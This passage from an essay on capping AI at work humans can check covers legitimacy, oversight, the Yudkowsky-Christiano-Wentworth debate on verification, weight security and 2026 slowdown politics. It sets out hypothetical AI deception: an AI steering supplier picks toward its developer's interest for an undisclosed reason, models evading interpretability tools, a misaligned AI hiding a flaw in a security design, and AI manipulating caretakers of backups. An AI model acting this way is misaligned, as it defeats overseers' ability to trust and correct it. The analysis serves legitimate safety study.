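Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. Legislators can hold a central bank accountable even though its economists know more than they do, because they can compare inflation with the target, question the bank's governor and appoint a new one. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still check inflation and replace the governor. But all three checks would weaken together under an AI whose performance nobody could independently assess, because legislators wouldn't know whether its explanation was honest or whether it deserved to be replaced.

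Rost considers the reply that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it, whether or not they understand it. People could judge an AI authority by its record. Rost finds this the most promising defence of AI authority, but thinks it weakens as the AI becomes more capable, since the AI could influence the measures people use to judge it.

These arguments are about AI with binding authority and don't carry over to every use of AI. A town can reasonably install a battery that nobody understands if it has passed its tests, but the town's courts shouldn't imprison someone for reasons nobody can follow, even if their record is good. Rost also acknowledges that a governing AI that had to reason in ways people can follow would lose whatever advantage it gained from reasoning in other ways.

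A ceiling may also help people remain capable of taking over when an AI fails. Park distinguishes a proof, which a machine can produce, from understanding, an ability people acquire over years of training. He describes researchers who trained a small neural network on a simple kind of arithmetic and then worked out how it got its answers. The network had converted addition into rotation around a circle, and the researchers recognised this only because they already knew the mathematics. Microscope AI would need many people with this kind of knowledge.

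Park fears that the United States is losing mathematicians. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. He attributes this to budget cuts and to the belief that there is less reason to pay mathematicians if machines can do mathematics. A ceiling on AI would give institutions a reason to keep employing people who can check its work, but their successors wouldn't get trained if AI had taken the junior jobs.

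### Clear outputs and long sequences

Understanding what an AI produces is different from understanding the AI. Suppose an AI recommends suppliers to a company and explains each choice clearly. Usually two suppliers are equally good, and the AI always picks the one that will make the company more dependent on the AI's developer. Each recommendation is sensible, and the reasons given for it are true. After 20 such choices, a careful manager would have approved any of more than a million combinations, and the AI has selected one of them for a reason it never disclosed.

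Examining the AI's internal workings might reveal the reason, but Hubinger thinks it could be very difficult to make tools that work on a model actively trying to fool them. Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require anyone to discover the AI's motives, but it would block the recommendations only if the specification mentioned dependence, and whoever wrote the specification might not have thought of it.

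Even without any hidden motive, a series of comprehensible steps can also lead to an outcome nobody chose. Rost describes legislatures that see an AI perform well in one area and lawfully give it another. Each decision is democratic, but together they leave the legislatures with little to decide. A city that handed over 5% of its remaining decisions each year would keep about 60% after ten years and 36% after twenty. Emergencies could speed this up, since people are likely to approve an AI's unauthorised action afterwards if it worked.

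People would have to review the whole arrangement from time to time and be able to undo it. Reviewing each step more carefully wouldn't help, because no single step is wrong. Rost's hypothetical governing AI would need regular reauthorisation. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that their systems could run for a fixed period, then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless people verified them again. But city officials may feel obliged to renew an AI system if the city no longer employs anyone who can run its water supply.

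### What a ceiling forgoes

The most obvious objection to limiting AI to work that humans can evaluate is that people would die of diseases that a less restricted AI could have cured. The number of deaths would depend on whether people must understand why a treatment works or only test it in reliable trials. Requiring understanding would have ruled out lithium, which doctors adopted without knowing how it worked. Microscope AI requires understanding and would rule out a great deal of medicine, while STEM AI can rely on trials.

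Even a ceiling that requires only reliable tests excludes some things, such as the particle accelerator based on physics that humans can't understand. Bengio and colleagues defend caution in such cases with the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid experiments that might cause extreme harm when nobody knows how likely that harm is. Critics can answer that forgoing a cure also does serious harm. The principle is most convincing against actions that could cause irreversible, worldwide damage, and is a weak reason to reject an odd-looking drug that researchers can try on a few volunteers.

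### DeepMind's planning assumption

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its plan for avoiding severe harm from AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI at human ability, an assumption they call "no human ceiling". They give the example of AlphaFold, whose ability with proteins is far beyond any person's. Supervising an AI becomes harder the more its abilities exceed those of its overseers, so their methods use AI as well as humans to oversee AI.

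Someone can accept this assumption about what AI will be able to do and still support a ceiling on what people let it do. Several people who worked on MONA, including Farquhar and Lindner, also co-wrote the DeepMind plan. But the assumption counts against any plan that relies on AI staying understandable without a deliberate limit.

Shah and colleagues limit their plan to AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave new risks from superintelligence for later. They also assume that AI's abilities won't make large, sudden jumps for a given increase in computing and research, which would let developers test the methods on each system before building a much stronger one.

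### Permanent and rising ceilings

The proposals differ in how far their limits on AI could rise. A permanent ceiling limits AI to what people can judge or understand with roughly their present abilities. A rising ceiling lets AI do more as better evaluation expands the evaluable set *E*.

| Proposal | What people check | What could raise the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Each recommendation | Better ways to judge recommendations |
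| Microscope AI | Knowledge found inside the model | Better explanations, up to what a person can learn |
| STEM AI | Results, mainly by testing them | Better tests, though the ban on learning about people stays |
| Guaranteed safe AI | World model, specification and verifier | Better models and specifications |
| Scientist AI | Probabilities and the reasons for them | Safety research done with its help |
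| Aguirre's limits | Computing power and the combination of abilities | A political decision, once people can control stronger systems |

Microscope AI needs a nearly permanent ceiling, because a person has to absorb whatever the model has learned. STEM AI needs a permanent restriction on subject matter but none on difficulty. Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI work best with a rising ceiling, and Bengio and colleagues say they hope to use Scientist AI to develop superintelligence more safely. MONA's ceiling also rises if its overseers improve.

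The reasons for a ceiling differ in the same way. A rising ceiling is enough for finding errors if the new methods do find them. Rost's argument about legitimacy supports a permanent ceiling for AI that governs people, because better tools can remove opacity but not incomprehensibility. Park's concern about competence also requires some permanent limit, because people can't take over from a failed AI if they can judge its work only with that AI's help.

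If the ceiling can rise, somebody has to decide when. That decision should be based on evidence that overseers have become better at catching errors, including planted ones, and not merely on the arrival of a more capable AI. People must also be able to lower the ceiling if later tests show that overseers have fallen behind, which will be difficult once hospitals and companies depend on the work that the higher ceiling allowed.

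## Whether checkable work can protect against unchecked AI

A limit that keeps AI to work people can check binds only the developers who accept it. If a rival builds an AI that acts in ways nobody can judge, and it turns out to be dangerous, it will endanger careful people as much as careless ones. Developers who accept the limit would have to protect themselves with checkable work, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks no checkable work is powerful enough to do that.

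### Yudkowsky's argument

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. A pivotal act is an action large enough to end the danger that someone builds a catastrophic AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody must stop everyone else from building catastrophic AI.
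2. An act weak enough for people to check is too weak to do this.
3. An act strong enough to do it relies on knowledge that people lack, and its effects pass through parts of the world they can't predict, so they can't check it.
4. Therefore nobody can save the world using only acts that people have checked.

Yudkowsky thinks somebody must stop other developers from building AI that destroys the world, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five more will be. He argues that building only weak, safe systems doesn't help, and compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but won't stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of a pivotal act is using an AI to destroy all the world's GPUs.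 He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act needs.

He thinks weak acts can't be enough, because if they were, people could carry them out without waiting for AI. To explain why people can't check strong ones, he imagines showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century. They couldn't tell from the design that cold air would come out, because the cooling depends on physics they don't know.

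The conclusion follows from the premises, but the air conditioner example also suggests a weakness. Someone in the thirteenth century who couldn't follow the design could still switch on a finished air conditioner and feel the cold air. Doctors came to accept lithium through the same kind of outcome-based evaluation. Yudkowsky can answer that this doesn't work for a pivotal act, such as destroying the world's GPUs, because nobody can practice it repeatedly. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether protection has to come from one enormous act.

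### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that AI could well disempower humanity permanently and that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters. But he considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger through several contributions, none of which has to be decisive alone: advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI could have exploited to grow explosively.

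Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year and that each of ten measures cuts the remaining risk by a fifth. Together they reduce it to 10% × 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.1% a year. People could check and correct each measure separately, but the measures would give little protection against an AI strong enough to defeat all ten at once.

Much of the disagreement is about whether such an AI could appear suddenly. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps in ability. Christiano expects that before any AI can easily overpower humanity, somewhat weaker ones will either have done serious harm in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human technology. In the second case, defenders would be much better equipped than people are today.

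Christiano also objects to pivotal acts because a company that could destroy everyone's chips could also dictate a new world order, and governments would see the company as a threat to their existence. He thinks it would be unusual for governments to restrict powerful computers through ordinary politics, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is.

As for whether people could check AI's contributions, Christiano thinks verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. When a reader asked for examples, he gave several:

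- A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. In machine learning, they may also need to see the code or an independent replication.
- A customer can judge a program more easily than write it, if they can use it and get clear explanations and good tests.
- Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented it.
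- Someone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it is a good one without being able to build it.

He also thinks it is easier to evaluate philosophy papers and ideas about alignment than to produce them. He finds this obvious, but admits that the evidence is less objective and that other people have different intuitions.

### Wentworth's rejoinder

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks checking work is often about as hard as producing it, because the hard part of both is knowing what to look for. For example, someone who can't program can see that a program runs, but may not think to ask whether programmers can understand or change it.

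Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, believes that if he picked one of his possessions at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a fault that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. He has often had a sore neck, for example, and only later realised that his chair and screen forced him to sit awkwardly. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get research with hidden faults for the same reason.

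He also gives examples from design. A client who hires a contractor to write part of an app could demand a formal proof that the code does what the client wants. But stating exactly what the client wants would take at least as much work as writing the code. In another example, 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product, which fails at launch. The worker who built one of the connectors may be unable to find out, even afterwards, whether it caused the failure.

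Wentworth has tested one of his examples, a portable air conditioner described in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Buyers rated it 4.7 out of 5 although it had only one hose. It cools some of the room's air and uses more of it to carry heat out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace what was blown out. With a second hose, it could use outside air to carry the heat away.

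Wentworth predicted that a second hose would increase the temperature difference between the room and the outdoors by at least 50%, and probably by about 100%. Christiano predicted 33–43%. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports smaller increases than either predicted, 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. Wentworth then noticed that the room stayed much cooler than the outdoors even with the air conditioner off. Compared with that baseline, and with the fan on high, one hose cooled the room by 1.4°C and two hoses by 2.8°C. He had not planned this analysis and warned readers to be suspicious of it.

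One critic replied that the single-hose machine had made the room comfortable, which was all most buyers wanted, and that people who want a two-hose model can already buy one. So the test doesn't prove that the buyers made a mistake. It gives some support to both sides of the larger dispute. As Christiano would expect, Wentworth could test the air conditioner with thermometers and cardboard in far less time than building a better one would take. But two careful people who knew exactly which flaw they were looking for still chose a measure that mostly missed it.

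In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Rohin Shah objected that Christiano had claimed only that checking is easier than producing, not that checking is easy. A badly designed refrigerator is evidence against Christiano's claim only if building a better one would be easier than noticing the flaw. The objection is fair, but protection from dangerous AI requires checking to be good enough as well as easier. Another commenter objected that even if some properties of an AI are hard to verify, most of the important ones may not be. Wentworth replied that one such property could be enough to make delegation unsafe. If people can't verify a property that their survival depends on, such as the AI not strategically deceiving them, they can't safely delegate the work of aligning the AI, however many other properties they can verify.

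### A system for protecting model weights

A system that protects an AI model's weights is a good test of both views. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Suppose an AI designs a new security system for them, and the AI's overseers must decide whether to install it. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, and a single theft is enough because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

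Overseers can easily check an AI's claim that the system has a flaw. They put dummy weights in a test copy of the system, run the AI's attack, and see whether it extracts the weights. They don't have to understand the attack, so even an AI far cleverer than they are can usefully search for flaws.

It is much harder to check that no flaws remain. Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's remark that anyone can invent a security system that "he himself cannot break". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the design has 20 flaws and a review team finds each one with a probability of 95%. The chance that the team misses at least one is

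1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

A second team that is just as good and makes independent mistakes reduces the chance that a flaw survives to about 5%. But if each flaw has a 2% chance of being a kind that neither team knows to look for, the chance that at least one survives is at least 33%, and adding more teams with the same knowledge can't bring it below that.

Cryptographers deal with this by inviting many rivals to attack a proposed design for years before anyone relies on it. Bernstein notes in *Cryptographic Competitions* that such competitions are widely considered the safest way to choose an algorithm. Reviews without such scrutiny have let bad designs through. In 2006 the US standards agency approved a random-number generator called Dual EC DRBG. In 2007 researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. Bernstein cites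 later reviews that blamed weaknesses in the agency's procedures.

That case is worrying because somebody may have put the flaw there deliberately, and a misaligned AI could do the same. Readers of Christiano's essay argued that checking may stop being easier than producing when the producer wants to deceive the checker. Christiano replied that building a useless chip that looks good is harder than building a good chip, and that recognising an argument that exposes the useless chip would be easier than designing the chip. His reply seems right for chips, which have to run fast when people test them, but it is less convincing for security, where a designer can make 99% of a system excellent and hide one weakness in the rest.

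In the discussion of Leike's proposal for automating alignment research, Wentworth argued more generally that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page proposals that would persuade a reviewer would also be correct, because correctness is a demanding extra condition. Christiano replied that this is equally true of proposals by people, who do sometimes write good ones, and that an argument whose conclusion is the same regardless of the reviewer's skill must be leaving out something important. Wentworth responded that human authors can rely on their own reasoning as well as on how the result looks, whereas an AI's stated reasoning may be fake.

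Another participant questioned what counts as the effort of checking. Learning how to recognise a good cipher may have taken about ten times as much effort as designing AES, the cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic, and nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. But cryptographers can apply what they learned to every later cipher, so each new check takes far less effort than the first. Overseers of AI may likewise have to put in the most effort at the start, when mistakes would be most harmful.

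AI has begun to change the balance between attack and defence. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* describes attacks that Anthropic's AI found in 2026 on weakened versions of ciphers, including a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. The AI achieved the first result by applying well-known tools more thoroughly than people had, without fundamentally new mathematics. Defenders can run the same search before they install a system, but an attacker may run it a year later with a better AI.

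So Christiano is right about each reported flaw, while Wentworth's point holds for the design as a whole. But the overseers may not need to know whether the design is flawless. If they add the new system to the existing one, so that a thief has to defeat both, they only need to be confident that the addition doesn't weaken the existing one. That is a narrower question, although new security software can give attackers a way in.

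### Competing with a developer that has no ceiling

If one developer accepts a ceiling and its main rival doesn't, the careful developer's losses depend on how much useful work lies outside the evaluable set *E*. It loses little in mathematics, where a computer can check the proofs, but may lose a lot in AI research if people have to approve each new training method. If the rival lets its AI make these decisions and progresses twice as fast, its lead grows each year by the amount of progress the careful developer makes in a year.

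The rival can also sell more capable products sooner and spend the revenue on more chips. The careful developer keeps some customers, since a hospital or bank that would have to pay for failures has a reason to prefer checked work. The rival will have some failures, as the engineers did when they chose the harmful battery design. But a few years of good luck might be enough for the rival to dominate the market.

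Competition between the United States and China gives some idea of the size of these losses. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and may benefit from spying. If American companies held each new model back for six extra months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to learn from during that time, so the gap might barely change.

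Limits on computing power would cost American companies more of their lead, but less than people might expect, because each improvement in AI takes several times as much computing as the one before. If the computing that goes into the best models grows by a factor *g* each year, a developer that keeps only a fraction *f* of its computing falls behind by

log(1/*f*) / log(*g*) years.

If *g* is 4, a value chosen only for illustration, giving up half the computing causes a six-month delay. That is nearly all of the American lead as ChinaTalk estimates it, but Chinese developers would also slow down because they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. It also expects American companies to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese companies. These estimates are for a slower pace of development, and a ceiling that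 ruled out whole kinds of work could lead to larger losses.

Of the benefits lost by relying only on AI work that people can check, defence matters most to Yudkowsky. A careful developer must use defences that people can check, while a rogue AI can use any attack that works. But the developer can still let its own AI invent attacks that no human can follow and run them against isolated copies of its systems. People can see whether an attack succeeds without understanding how it works, so only the repairs have to be understandable or testable.

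Some checkable defences also work against attacks nobody has foreseen. A hospital that keeps a copy of its records offline can restore them whichever software flaw an attacker used. A good enough air filter removes a new virus as well as a known one, because its performance depends on the size of the particles, not their genes. Such defences block a step that many attacks share, so people can test them without listing the attacks.

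Defences that block one step of an attack fail when the attack doesn't need that step. An offline copy won't help if the AI persuades the person who looks after it to destroy it. Yudkowsky expects such attacks because people understand human minds so poorly, and he thinks an AI could influence those minds in ways that would look like magic. Christiano replies that an AI trained mainly for research would probably become superhuman at research at least as early as at manipulation. If so, people could use it to develop much better defences before they faced such attacks. There is little evidence yet for either prediction, and a developer might also train an AI specifically to persuade people.

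### Agreements to slow down

If all the leading developers accepted the same limit, none would fall behind the others, though they would still give up any discoveries that nobody could evaluate. Such an agreement would also weaken Yudkowsky's first premise, because inspectors, rather than an AI, could stop people from building catastrophic AI. It would have to cover everyone able to build such an AI, and its members would need a way to detect cheating. Yudkowsky thinks an agreement would only delay the danger unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely around the world. A delay could still be valuable if people used it to get better at evaluating AI's work.

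Calls for such coordination grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to develop ways to slow AI down if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace AI development. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the commitments that he, OpenAI's leaders and others then made.

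President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that he sees AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the United States could slow down alone and probably stay ahead, which weakens this objection. But the United States could still lose its lead if rivals can steal its models. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. Better security for weights, of the kind the overseers were considering, would make a slowdown easier to accept.

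Wiblin also reports that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November's elections. To override a veto by Trump, they would need up to 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have better prospects, such as requiring companies to secure their models' weights before training more powerful models.

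On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards, not to any incident, and that smaller research projects are continuing. He wants federal law to require companies to assess the risks before each training run, and to let a regulator block the release of models that are too dangerous. A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Their proposal is closer to a ceiling than Anthropic's pause is, but an AI within such limits could still do work that people can't evaluate.

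The Trump administration has been working on a narrower agreement with six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by independent board members by the end of January. The White House also repeated its view that the recent discoveries about cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The deadlines announced at the meeting are for monitoring and auditing, and don't limit how capable the companies may make their models.
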